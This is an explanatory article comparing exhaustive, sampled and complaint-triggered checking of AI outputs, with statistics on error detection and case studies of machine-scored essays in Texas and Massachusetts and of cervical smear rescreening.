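# Checking every AI output, checking a sample, or checking when an affected person asks

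## Three ways to check an AI system's outputs, and what each can find

Schools, insurers, welfare agencies, online platforms and employers use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, such as marking an essay, refusing a claim or taking down a post. Some of these results are wrong, so the organisation responsible has to decide which ones someone will check. Checking all of them is expensive. Checking a small sample leaves most of the mistakes in place, and waiting for complaints shifts much of the work to the people affected.

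An *output* is one result that an AI system produces: a score, a decision, a message, or a task completed by an AI agent (a system that carries out a multi-step job on its own). *Exhaustive monitoring* means checking every output. A machine or a person can do this, and the two differ so much in cost and quality that the term is of little use unless you know which one is checking. *Sampled monitoring* means checking a fraction of outputs, which the organisation picks at random or by a risk rule, such as "every claim above a certain sum". *Request-triggered review* means checking an output because a person it affects, or someone acting for them, contests it.

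*Mandatory review* overlaps with these arrangements. A rule requires a check of every output in a certain class, whether or not anyone asks. The class often consists of *adverse decisions*, outputs that refuse, remove or reduce something for the person concerned. For example, a rule that a doctor must look at every refusal of treatment makes checking exhaustive for refusals but does not cover approvals.

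The arrangements also differ in timing. Exhaustive and sampled checks can take place before an output has any effect, so the mistakes they find can be corrected before they affect anyone. A request from an affected person nearly always comes afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) base their account of AI supervision on this difference. They use "control" for supervision that aims to prevent failures beforehand or in real time, and "oversight" for supervision that often detects and repairs them later. They class the right to appeal an automated judgment to a human as remedial oversight. A person whose benefit is stopped may win an appeal, but will still have gone without the money in the meantime.

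### Measuring errors and stopping them

Organisations check outputs for two purposes, and an arrangement that serves one of them well may be nearly useless for the other.

The first purpose is to estimate the *error rate*, the share of all outputs that are wrong by a stated standard. The standard might be a second human marker, a statute or a later biopsy, and the error rate is undefined without one. An organisation wants this number when it decides whether to buy a system, keep it or switch it off. The second purpose is to stop individual errors. The relevant measure is the *share of errors caught*, which is the number of wrong outputs that reviewers find and correct, divided by the number of all wrong outputs. It depends heavily on *coverage*, the share of outputs that a stated kind of reviewer, machine or human, examines.

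Both purposes depend on the reviewer's ability to recognise errors. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two ways human review fails. A reviewer may slip, in which case a further review can help. A reviewer may also lack the understanding needed to recognise a certain type of failure, and further review by people with the same gap does not help. This second kind of failure also biases measurement. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the errors they meet, a sample will give an estimate of about 0.8% when the true error rate is 1%, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise but no more accurate.

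### What a random sample can detect

Suppose that a share *p* of outputs is wrong and that the reviewer recognises every error. One output drawn at random is then correct with probability 1 − *p*. If the reviewer draws *n* outputs independently, the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of a system's outputs contain errors, a reviewer who checks a hundred at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one error. More than a third of such reviews will find nothing wrong.

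For a 95% chance that at least one error turns up in *n* checks, (1 − *p*)^*n* must equal 0.05, where *p* is the proportion of outputs that contain the error. This gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the number of checks needed is about 3/*p*. An error that occurs once in 100 outputs therefore needs about 300 checks, and one that occurs once in 100,000 needs about 300,000, which is impractical for most organisations if people do the reading.

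The same equation can also be used to estimate how high the error rate could be when a reviewer has made *n* checks without finding an error. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) brought the rule to surgeons' attention in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. Depending on the series, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates that fit the data at that level) was anywhere from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. The smallest series could not exclude a rate of 12 in 100, which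 would be appalling. The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases and tolerable below that. At 20 cases, the rule gives 15%, while the exact figure is 14%.

An organisation that has tried an AI system on 300 cases without a mistake can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which on a million outputs would be 10,000 mistakes. But this upper bound is a worst case and a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that upper 95% bounds, chosen to be conservative, may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. The organisation might budget for 10,000 corrections when the true number is 50. The paper recommends a Bayesian approach, which puts existing knowledge about the event into a prior distribution and carries forward the whole range of uncertainty instead of only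 its upper bound.

The bound also applies only to the set of outputs the reviewer sampled from. If the vendor replaces the model, or a different kind of case starts to come in, the earlier run of outputs without errors is weak evidence about the new ones, and the reviewer has to start the count again.

### A million outputs

Suppose a system produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are wrong, and a person needs two minutes to check each output. Checking them all takes 33,333 hours, about a year's work for twenty people. Checking a random sample of 1% takes 333 hours, a little over two months' work for one person.

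The reviewer can expect to find 10 errors in those 10,000 outputs. If exactly 10 turn up, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. That is precise enough for many decisions, because it rules out error rates as high as 1% or as low as 0.01%. Sampling four times as many outputs would make the interval about half as wide. The size of the whole batch hardly matters, so 10,000 checks would give almost the same precision for ten million outputs.

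Checking a 1% sample stops almost no errors, because about 990 of the 1,000 wrong outputs are in the part nobody read. A better random draw would not help, since a random sample contains errors in the same proportion as the rest of the outputs, on average. Whether the organisation checks 1% of outputs or all of them, a reviewer reads about 1,000 outputs, which takes 33 hours, for every error found.

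Selecting outputs by a risk rule can find more errors than random sampling. If the organisation picks its 10,000 outputs by a rule that happens to capture 200 of the 1,000 errors, reviewers find twenty times as many errors in the same 333 hours. But the organisation can't use the 2% error rate among the selected outputs to estimate how many of the other 990,000 are wrong. It still needs to check a random sample of those to find out.

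People checking every output would in principle find all 1,000 errors, but human attention tends to fade when errors are this rare. A machine can check every output far more cheaply and pass the doubtful ones to a person, which is called *escalation*. An organisation can also combine these machine checks with human checks of a sample. It then relies on the machine to recognise the errors.

### When checking waits for a request

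Request-triggered review catches an error only if three things happen in turn. The person has to become aware that the output exists and may be wrong. Having become aware, the person has to file a request. And the reviewer, faced with a wrong output, has to reverse it. The share of errors caught is the product:

awareness × filing × reversal when wrong.

With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, the share of wrong outputs that get corrected is 4.8%, or 48 of the 1,000 in the example. Because the factors multiply, the smallest one limits the result most. Perfect reviewers would raise the share to only 6%, whereas doubling the filing rate would raise it to 9.6%. Shortening a nine-page appeal form can therefore correct more errors than training the staff who review appeals.

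The calculation assumes that every error hurts someone who would want it corrected. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) discusses a model by the economist Prendergast in which this assumption systematically fails. In the model, clients of a public agency complain when it denies them a benefit but stay silent when it grants one, rightly or wrongly. If half of the 1,000 errors favoured the people concerned, requests would correct 24 errors instead of 48. Improving the complaint procedure would not help correct the 500 errors in people's favour.

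Review requests are also a poor measure of how often a system is wrong, because people choose whether to make them. Organisations often publish a *reversal rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that the review changes, and readers easily mistake it for the error rate. Suppose the million outputs include 100,000 adverse decisions, with all 1,000 errors among them. On the values above, 60 of the people with a wrong decision ask for a review and 48 win. If most people with a correct adverse decision accept it and only one in a thousand asks for a review, that adds 99 requests, all of which fail. The reversal rate is then 48 out of 159, or 30%, although the system is wrong in 0.1% of its outputs and 1% of its adverse decisions.

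The reversal rate also depends on which people contest their decisions. If people with correct decisions contest them as often as people with wrong ones, at 6%, the organisation receives 6,000 requests and reverses the same 48, a rate of 0.8%, even though the system is unchanged. A high reversal rate may therefore come from a bad system, or from a good one whose users complain only when they have a strong case. To tell these apart, one needs the *take-up* (the share of people entitled to a review who ask for one) and, better still, a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested. Some reversals do not indicate a mistake in the output, because people who appeal may send documents that the system never had.

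Still, when reviewers reverse a large share of contested outputs, the organisation has reason to look for the same faults in outputs that nobody contested.

Mandatory review of adverse decisions removes the first two factors from the product, because affected people no longer have to notice or file anything. The only remaining factor is the reviewer's ability to recognise a wrong decision. The table compares this with the other arrangements, assuming that people do all the checking, spend two minutes on each output and correct 80% of the errors they encounter.

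| Arrangement | Outputs checked | Hours | Errors met | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 1,000,000 | 33,333 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Random 1% sample | 10,000 | 333 | 10 | 8 |
| Mandatory review of adverse decisions | 100,000 | 3,333 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Review on request (30% reversal rate) | 159 | 5 | 60 | 48 |

Review on request takes very little reviewer time in this example, but the figures somewhat understate it. A contested case usually needs more than two minutes. At half an hour each, the 159 reviews take about 80 hours, and the organisation's accounts don't include the time people spend on their requests. Mandatory review looks good because all the errors in the example happen to be adverse. The 80% figure is its weak point, because a reviewer who must go through 100,000 refusals, 99% of them correct, with no objection from the person to work with, may well do worse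 than one who reads a contested file.

If reviewers approve whatever the system proposes, they will spend 3,333 hours on the 100,000 refusals without correcting any errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that governments present human oversight as a safeguard against algorithmic harm with little empirical evidence that it reliably protects people. It proposes requiring agencies to show that human oversight improves outcomes before they rely on it.

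### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists debated a very similar choice decades before it arose for AI. Critics had charged that the US Congress neglected to oversee the government agencies to which it delegated power. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) replied that what looked like neglect was a preference for "fire alarm" over "police patrol" oversight. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for trouble itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups do the watching, by giving them access to information and standing to challenge an agency in court. Checking every AI output or a sample corresponds to police patrol oversight, while checking when an affected person asks corresponds to fire alarm oversight.

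Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, starts from the premises that both kinds of oversight are available, that patrols take a lot of resources, that members of Congress seek credit and avoid blame because they want re-election, and that agencies act as agents of Congress. Legislators will therefore prefer alarms, which direct their effort to what constituents care about and leave most of the work of monitoring to others. They also won't neglect oversight, since alarms let them benefit from it while using almost none of their own resources. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, an archived set of graduate students' notes and not an authoritative source, gives a further reason: statutes often state their goals so vaguely that a violation is hard to detect until someone complains.

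This is a persuasive explanation of why overseers choose alarms, but it isn't evidence that alarms catch most errors. The legislator in the argument maximises credit per hour of effort, and so has no reason to care about an injury that no constituent reports. An organisation that judges its AI system by the complaints it receives treats unreported errors the same way.

Ten years later, McCubbins returned to these weaknesses with Lupia. Their *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994) lists three sources from which a legislator can learn what an agency does, and describes serious drawbacks in each. Direct monitoring takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. Rereading every output of an AI system has the same drawback if the organisation bought the system to save reading. The agency's own reports come from the party with the most to hide. Informed third parties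 require little effort from the legislator, but they have their own interests and may misrepresent what they saw. The legislator can learn from them only by knowing something about their motives, and Lupia and McCubbins argue that Congress has many ways to shape those motives.

The most important objection for AI systems is that some affected people never raise an alarm. *Awareness* in the request formula can be close to zero. A job applicant whom a program ranked too low to reach a recruiter hears nothing, and cannot tell whether the ranking was wrong or the other applicants were stronger, or even that a program was involved. *Filing* can also be close to zero, because people lack time, money or advice. *Comment on Lupia & McCubbins* (1994) models this as a difference between organised and unorganised interests: an organised group has the expertise to understand what an agency's proposal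 will do, while an unorganised one must first spend resources to find out. A hospital chain that disputes insurance refusals every day resembles an organised group, while a patient who gets one refusal in ten years resembles an unorganised one. The people best equipped to raise alarms will then raise the most, even if the system errs more often in other people's cases.

McCubbins and Schwartz partly answer this by treating the alarm as something the overseer builds. Congress can widen access to information and make it easier for people to act together. Similarly, an organisation can tell people that a machine made the decision, give reasons, and accept requests by telephone. This raises both factors but also leads to more reviews. It does little for harms that one person can't see, such as a system marking one group of students slightly too low. Those harms show up only when thousands of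 outputs are compared, which requires a patrol.

An alarm that goes off too often may be ignored. Cameron and Gordon describe research on appeal courts in which a dissenting judge serves as the alarm for the Supreme Court. A judge with extreme views dissents so often, and over such marginal matters, that the Supreme Court may stop listening. Someone must also respond to the alarm, and Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far less about individual legislators' decisions to intervene than about the procedures that invite complaints. Cameron and Gordon conclude in the published version of their chapter, in *Accountability Reconsidered* (2023), that alarms sometimes help voters but remain a distant second-best to a fully informed electorate. One reason is that politicians may try to reduce the chance of bad news even when this leaves voters worse off. Similarly, a benefits agency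 might grant doubtful claims because refusals bring complaints.

Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) applies this literature to AI in public administration. Standard complaint and appeal routes, together with routine records, make it easier for outsiders to verify that something went wrong, so alarms work better. But Peterson's formal model also shows that stable criteria and repeatable checks create a fixed boundary between what passes and what draws scrutiny. Officials of a later government who want to abuse the system can study that boundary from inside and learn how to avoid scrutiny. The model shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Even so, it gives a reason to keep some checks random, even where a risk rule would find more errors per hour, because an insider who has learned the rule still cannot predict which cases will be picked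 at random.

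## Machine-scored school essays in Texas and Massachusetts

Texas uses nearly all of these checks on the same school essays. A program scores every essay written in English, people rescore a sample, and a district or parent can ask for a person to rescore an essay after the results are out. Since December 2025, the state has also automatically rescored an essay when one more point would move the student up a level. Massachusetts has people reread a smaller sample. In 2025, it learned of a scoring fault from a teacher.

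Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade, at about age eight, through high school. A low score can put a student in remedial classes or delay graduation. The Texas Education Agency also uses the results to rate schools and districts from A to F. The Texas Tribune explained in April 2024 that if a school gets a failing rating five years in a row, the state's education commissioner must close it or appoint a board of managers.

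The Texas legislature required that, from 2023, at least a quarter of the points on state tests come from questions that are not multiple choice. Students wrote about 15.8 million answers in 2024, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025), and the agency had to score them and report the results within 21 days. The agency estimated that scoring them all by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, and in December 2023 it began using an automated scoring engine. The engine predicts the score a trained person would give. It is not a chatbot and does not keep learning from the essays it scores.

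Reports differ on how much the number of scorers fell. The Texas Tribune reported that the agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 the next year. In May 2026, the Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 people, from about 15,000, and a net saving of $9.8 million.

### How Texas arrives at a score

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the scoring engine is trained and tested. People first score a set of trial answers to each question, about 3,000 of them according to The Austin Chronicle, and the engine is trained on those scores. The agency then tests the engine on new answers. To pass, the engine must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and its scores must have a similar distribution to theirs. The test therefore treats human scores as correct,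 although two people can score the same essay differently. The document does not give the agreement rate that the engine has to match.

When students take the test, the engine scores every answer in English, while people score all the Spanish tests. The engine also gives each score a confidence value, which estimates how likely a person would be to give the same score. Answers with low-confidence scores go to a human scorer, and many of them are on the border between two score points. Unusual answers also go to a human scorer, such as those that are very short, mostly copy the reading passage, stray off topic or use words that were not in the training set.

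People score at least 25% of the answers in each grade and subject. The engine flags some of these answers and the agency draws others at random, but the agency's description doesn't give the proportions. Only the randomly drawn answers can show how often the engine's scores differ from people's overall. When a person scores an answer, that score overrides the engine's.

The agency compares the two sets of scores daily. It told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers if the engine stops matching human scorers well enough. A fault found in the sample can therefore lead to corrected scores for answers outside the sample.

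All this happens before anyone receives a result. Once results are out, a parent or district can ask for a person to rescore a written answer, but district staff have to submit the request. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, they must include a purchase order number, because the agency charges the district $50 if the score does not improve.

### The 2025 requests

Texas students took more than 3 million reading tests in the 2024–25 school year. *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025) reports that by the end of July, the state education agency had received requests to rescore about 21,600 of them, or 0.7%. Nearly 6,200 had received higher scores, and the agency was still working through requests.

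In 2025, the Dallas Independent School District submitted 5,420 tests for review, a quarter of the state's total, and 35% of the scores rose. In 2024, it had asked for reviews of some 4,600 answers, of which about 43% rose. Dallas owed $50 for each of the roughly 3,520 tests that did not improve in 2025, about $176,000 in total, or $93 for every score that rose.

At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, scores rose on 22 of 59 contested tests, and seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. The principal, Ben Jones, doubted that parents at his school would have risked $50 for a second opinion, since most of its students come from low-income families. The district took that risk for them, which raised the filing rate in the request formula from close to zero,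 though only as far as its budget allowed. Dallas officials said in Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that they limited the number of tests they sent because of the fee.

The $50 fee is also high compared with the cost of ordinary scoring. In 2024, people did not score three-quarters of the 15.8 million answers. If paying people to score those would cost $15 million to $20 million, each answer would cost about $1.25 to $1.70. A request costs more than that to handle, because a test contains several written answers and a single request takes more handling than an essay in a large batch. Even so, the fee probably does more to discourage weak requests than to cover the cost of reading.

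### Was a raised score a wrong score?

Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, took the results as a reason to distrust the scoring. "One time may be an outlier," she told The Dallas Morning News. "I consider two times a pattern." Michelle Rinehart, who runs the small Alpine district in West Texas, sent in 79 tests for rescoring, and about 37% received higher scores. She wondered how many families had received incorrect results in the past.

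The agency told Rinehart that writing scores vary between scorers, that rescoring requests had covered both human and machine scores, and that districts usually submit tests whose scores have a reasonable chance of rising. Earlier in July 2025, the Fifteenth Court of Appeals had said that a rescore can show whether the engine and a human grader agreed, but not necessarily which was right. Districts had brought that suit to stop the state from publishing its 2024 school ratings.

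The agency's point about how districts choose their cases is reasonable. It also never lowers a score on review, so the published results show only the disagreements that raise a score. Suppose that a second scorer differs from the first on 40% of essays, and is higher as often as lower. If a district picked essays at random, 20% of the scores would rise, and the 20% that would have fallen would count as unchanged. A district that picked its cases with some care could increase the share that rise from 20% to 35%, even if the engine had no tendency to score low.

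The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, 85% received higher scores, compared with about 30% of the other tests it submitted. Across the state, about 70% of contested third-grade tests received higher scores. If second scores were as often lower as higher, no more than half of tests chosen at random would be expected to rise. Either districts were exceptionally good at picking third-grade essays that had been scored too low, or first scores in that grade were too low in general. Selection is still a possible explanation, since a teacher who rereads an essay before submitting it gives a kind of second opinion, but it would have to have worked far better in third grade than elsewhere.

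In nearly 40% of the Dallas third-grade cases, the gain was at least four points on a ten-point scale. A gain that large may still reflect an ordinary difference of opinion between scorers. Scorers use a five-point rubric, with up to three points for the development and organisation of ideas and up to two for language conventions, while the Texas Education Agency's *Additional STAAR Reports* shows essay scores from 0 to 10. If the agency doubles the rubric score, two scorers who differ by one point on each part will end up four points apart.

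The court's argument about which score was right also has a weakness. Under the agency's rules, a human score replaces the engine's whenever both exist. By that standard, the rescored essays originally had the wrong score, even if another person might have given a third score.

The court also did not find that the third-grade scores were accurate. It held that the districts could not sue, partly because they had offered only the doubts of school administrators, who were not experts in testing. The state's experts included Andrew Ho of Harvard and James Pellegrino, both members of the committee that advises Texas on its tests, and no expert contradicted them. Ho testified that the drop in results reflected a real decline in achievement.

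The agency has better evidence than either side does. Each essay in the random part of its human-scored sample has both an engine score and a human score. These essays were not picked for looking promising, and the human score can be lower or higher than the engine's. If the agency published the paired scores by grade, they would show whether the engine scored third-graders too low.

### Rescoring next to a boundary

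In September 2025 the Texas Legislature passed *H.B. No. 8*, which requires the agency to rescore a student's writing free of charge if one more point on it would lift the student to the next overall performance level. STAAR has four levels: did not meet, approaches, meets and masters.

The provision requires only that the agency "automatically rescore" the writing, and doesn't mention a person. But the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* describes essays as "automatically hand-rescored", and says the requirement begins in the 2027–28 school year, when new tests are due to replace STAAR. (An ECR, or extended constructed response, is an essay.) The agency started early, with the December 2025 tests, and districts receive a report that lists each rescored essay's old and new scores.

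This is mandatory review of scores near the boundary between two levels. They are chosen because a small error matters more there, regardless of how likely the score is to be wrong. One missing point near a boundary can keep a student out of the higher level, but in the middle of a level it wouldn't change the student's level.

The rule misses the largest errors. A student whose essay deserved six points and got none may be well short of the next level, and the agency will then rescore the essay only if someone asks. The rule also gives students just below a boundary a second chance without rechecking those who are just above it because of a generous score. If a fifth of second scores come out higher, about a fifth of the students just below each boundary will move up, even if the first scorer was unbiased and nobody writes any better. Allowing second scores to lower results would make little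 difference, because most students who lost a point would stay in the same level.

Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, proposed a wider rule in Government Technology, under which a person would reassess the writing of every student who fails a machine-scored section. This would catch a mistaken zero if it caused the student to fail. People would also have to read many more essays, and the rule would leave out students who passed but missed a higher level because of a scoring error.

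### The 2026 requests

Automatic rescoring did not reduce requests for review. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported 64,489 requests for the spring tests, more than 13,300 of which led to a higher score. Requests now covered about 2% of the 3.2 million reading tests.

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. The fees assume that every contested test without a higher score cost the district $50.

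| | Submitted | Share raised | Fees on unchanged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | 4,600 | 43% | $131,000 |
| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% | $176,000 |
| Dallas, 2026 | 5,100 | 34% | $168,000 |
| Texas, 2025 | 21,600 | 28% | $770,000 |
| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | 21% | $2.6 million |

The table has no state figure for 2024 because the published numbers conflict. Menchaca gives 2,758 requests on reading tests for the whole state that spring, which is fewer than Dallas says it made by itself. Dallas may have counted each answer separately or included other subjects, but neither source explains the difference.

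The state's reversal rate fell from 28% to 21% as requests tripled. Compared with 2025, districts made about 42,900 more requests and gained about 7,100 more score increases, a success rate of 17% on the additional requests. This is consistent with districts submitting their best cases first and then weaker ones. Automatic rescoring had also dealt with many of the cases closest to a boundary, so the lower reversal rate doesn't show that the scoring improved. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026), a San Antonio television station's reprint of Menchaca's article, quotes officials who said the free rescoring had freed money for further requests. One district moved on to students two points short of the next level.

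Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the rise to greater awareness, as superintendents had talked to one another and read the news coverage. Requests can therefore triple without any rise in errors. The agency has pointed out that only a very small share of all tests had their scores raised. But 98% of tests were uncontested in 2026, so that share is almost as poor a measure of the engine's accuracy as the reversal rate.

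Menchaca also reported that, of the tests whose scores rose, people had first scored 42% and the engine 58%. People score only about a quarter of answers, so if the same proportion holds for these tests, a human score was roughly twice as likely as a machine score to be raised on request. The engine passes borderline and unusual answers to people, so this difference doesn't show that people score worse. Still, it supports the agency's claim that much of the change in scores comes from ordinary differences between scorers.

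Districts choose which tests to contest partly for their own purposes. After the story appeared, KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) collected accounts from districts around San Antonio:

- North East submitted nothing, because its review of student scores suggested that rescoring would not improve scores or campus ratings.
- Northside used a model to pick campuses and submitted 60 tests from one of them. Three students reached a higher level.
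- Somerset found that the state had already rescored most of the essays its schools had flagged. It submitted four more, and three rose.
- Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City submitted 597 tests. Scores changed on 29% of those from grades 3 to 8 and on 8% of those from high school.

A student whose score is too low has little chance of a review unless a correction would help the school's rating or a parent intervenes. Schools have a strong incentive to request rescores that could raise their ratings. Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together had raised the ratings of five campuses.

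Northside also said that automatic rescoring had "impacted" 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8, but did not make clear whether the state had rescored that many tests or changed their scores. If the state rescored 23%, and other districts were similar, the boundary rule led to several hundred thousand human readings, about ten times the number of requests. Menchaca's report does not give a statewide count of the scores that automatic rescoring raised, so the results of the two kinds of review cannot yet be compared per hour of reading.

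In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported another correction that year, which gave about 27,200 students extra credit on reading tests. The credit was for answers of a word, number or short phrase. The engine had scored none of them, so the correction did not reflect a fault in its scoring. Content experts had reviewed answers that did not fit the scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first", in a yearly check that covered more than 1.6 million tests. The check raised the scores of twice as many students as all of that spring's requests did, and no school had to ask for it.

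### The Massachusetts fault

The Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS) also combines machine and human scoring. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (DESE), a scoring engine gives the first score to every essay in grades 3 to 8, and trained people give a second score to 10% of them. In grade 10, every essay gets both a machine score and a human one.

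In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not match their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received zero out of seven, and she gave it six. DESE passed the matter to its testing contractor, Cognia, which found a temporary technical issue and rescored the affected essays. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) gives the total as roughly 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.19%. DESE described this as one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average almost ten per district.

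The teacher's report exposed the fault even though people were already rereading a tenth of the essays. That sample was large enough to include faulty essays. If the fault struck at random and the readers drew their 10% at random, they would have reread about 140 faulty essays. By the detection formula, the chance that their sample contained none is 0.9^1400, which is effectively zero.

But a difference between a reader's score and the engine's does not necessarily indicate a fault. Suppose they differ on 20% of ordinary essays. A 10% sample of 750,000 essays contains 75,000, so about 15,000 will show a difference in a normal year. The 140 faulty essays add about 112, since the other 28 would have shown a difference anyway. This raises the disagreement rate from 20% to 20.15%. Chance alone typically moves the rate in a sample this size by about 0.15 percentage points, so anyone watching the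 overall rate would have no reason to investigate.

The result depends on how closely people and the engine normally agree. If they differ on only 5% of essays, the same fault moves the disagreement rate by more than twice the typical chance variation, which someone might notice. DESE's scoring page gives no agreement rate. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Analyzing the Use of Automated Scoring on Next-Generation MCAS Essays* (2019) reported "very high rates of agreement and consistency" between an engine and expert scorers in a pilot on one essay from 2017. The state then had the engine score close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests. Those trials took place years before the fault, and good agreement in a trial doesn't show how an engine behaves when something breaks.

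DESE has not said in either account what the 2025 sample contained. The readers may have seen the wrongly scored essays and recorded large score differences that nobody followed up. The fault may also have affected a batch of essays after people had finished rereading it, in which case the figure of 140 is too high.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that a human share of 10% might not yet be enough for results with such high stakes. If the share were doubled, readers would see about 280 faulty essays, but also twice as many ordinary disagreements. The shift in the overall disagreement rate would grow from about the size of a typical chance variation to one and a half times that size. Checking the size of each difference would probably help more. Two trained scorers will often be a point apart, but they should rarely be six points apart, and a few dozen such gaps in one batch would be hard to explain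 as differences in judgment. New Jersey used a rule of this kind around 2016, a former state testing director told Government Technology. Every essay had one human and one machine score, and a second person read it if the two were far apart.

The Lowell teacher could compare the score with the essay and with the student's usual writing. The timing also helped, because Massachusetts sends preliminary results to districts and gives them time to report problems before families see the full reports in the fall. The state resolved the issue in early August, so a request from one school led to about 1,400 corrections before most of the affected students had received a score.

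## Rechecking cervical smears: a random tenth or the slides a machine selects

Unlike the Lowell teacher, who could compare an essay with its score, a woman whose cervical smear comes back as normal has nothing to compare the result with. She also has little reason to ask for a second look, because it is the result she hoped for. Requests will therefore correct almost no wrongly normal results, and laboratories have to find these mistakes by rereading slides. Some laboratories began using machines to help with this in the 1990s. Machines are now used at the start of the process, where they choose which cells a person looks at first.

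A doctor or nurse takes cells from the cervix, and a laboratory stains them on a glass slide. A cytologist (a specialist in examining cells) then searches the slide under a microscope. Abnormal findings range from atypical cells of uncertain significance, through low-grade and high-grade lesions, to cancer. Doctors can treat lesions before they become cancer if someone finds them in time. A *false negative* is a slide that the laboratory reads as normal although the woman has an abnormality. In about two-thirds of false negatives, the abnormal cells never reached the slide, so rereading the slide cannot find them. In the rest, the cytologist overlooks or misjudges abnormal cells that are on the slide.

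*Risk factors of cervical cancer after a negative cytological diagnosis* followed women in Poland's screening programme for three years after a smear taken in 2010–2012. Of the 1,460 invasive cancers, 399 (27%) came after a normal result. Many of those slides may have contained no abnormal cells, but English data suggest that cytologists miss abnormal cells on a good number of such slides. Reviewers in England reread 3,759 slides that laboratories had called normal, all from women who later developed cervical cancer. According to *Histology Verification Demonstrates That Biospectroscopy Analysis of Cervical Cytology Identifies Underlying Disease*, they agreed with the first reading for only 45%, and called 23% high-grade, 21% low-grade and 11% inadequate. Reviewers who know that cancer followed may look harder and see more, so these figures probably overstate what a routine second reading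 would have found.

### The American 10% rule

In the United States, section 493.1274 of the federal regulations requires a laboratory to review slides from at least 10% of the cases its cytologists read as negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. The laboratory must finish the review before reporting the results, so any mistakes it finds don't reach the patient.

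A senior specialist must confirm every slide read as abnormal. The rule about refusals of treatment likewise makes review of unwelcome results mandatory. But the most dangerous mistakes in screening are abnormal slides read as normal, and the law requires rechecking only a sample of the slides read as normal, probably partly because they vastly outnumber the abnormal ones.

When a laboratory finds a high-grade lesion or cancer, the same regulation also requires it to reread the patient's slides from the previous five years that had been reported as normal. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and issue a corrected report.

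The risk-based part of the sample now often relies on a separate test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, reports that an accreditation checklist calls for laboratories to include normal smears from women who tested positive for the virus. Some laboratories reread all of these smears.

### What a random tenth finds

CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* warns that researchers have used "false negative rate" for two different quantities. One is the share of normal readings that are wrong, which was 2% in a study of 19,474 smears from two university medical centres. The other is the share of abnormal slides that the laboratory reads as normal, which was 30% in the same study.

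Suppose a laboratory reads 50,000 slides as normal and is wrong about 250 of them (0.5%). A random tenth is 5,000 slides, about 25 of them misread. Federal rules allow one person to read at most 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours. In *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Faison (2012) derives 4.8 minutes per slide from this limit. At that rate, rereading the sample takes 400 hours and rereading every slide takes 4,000.

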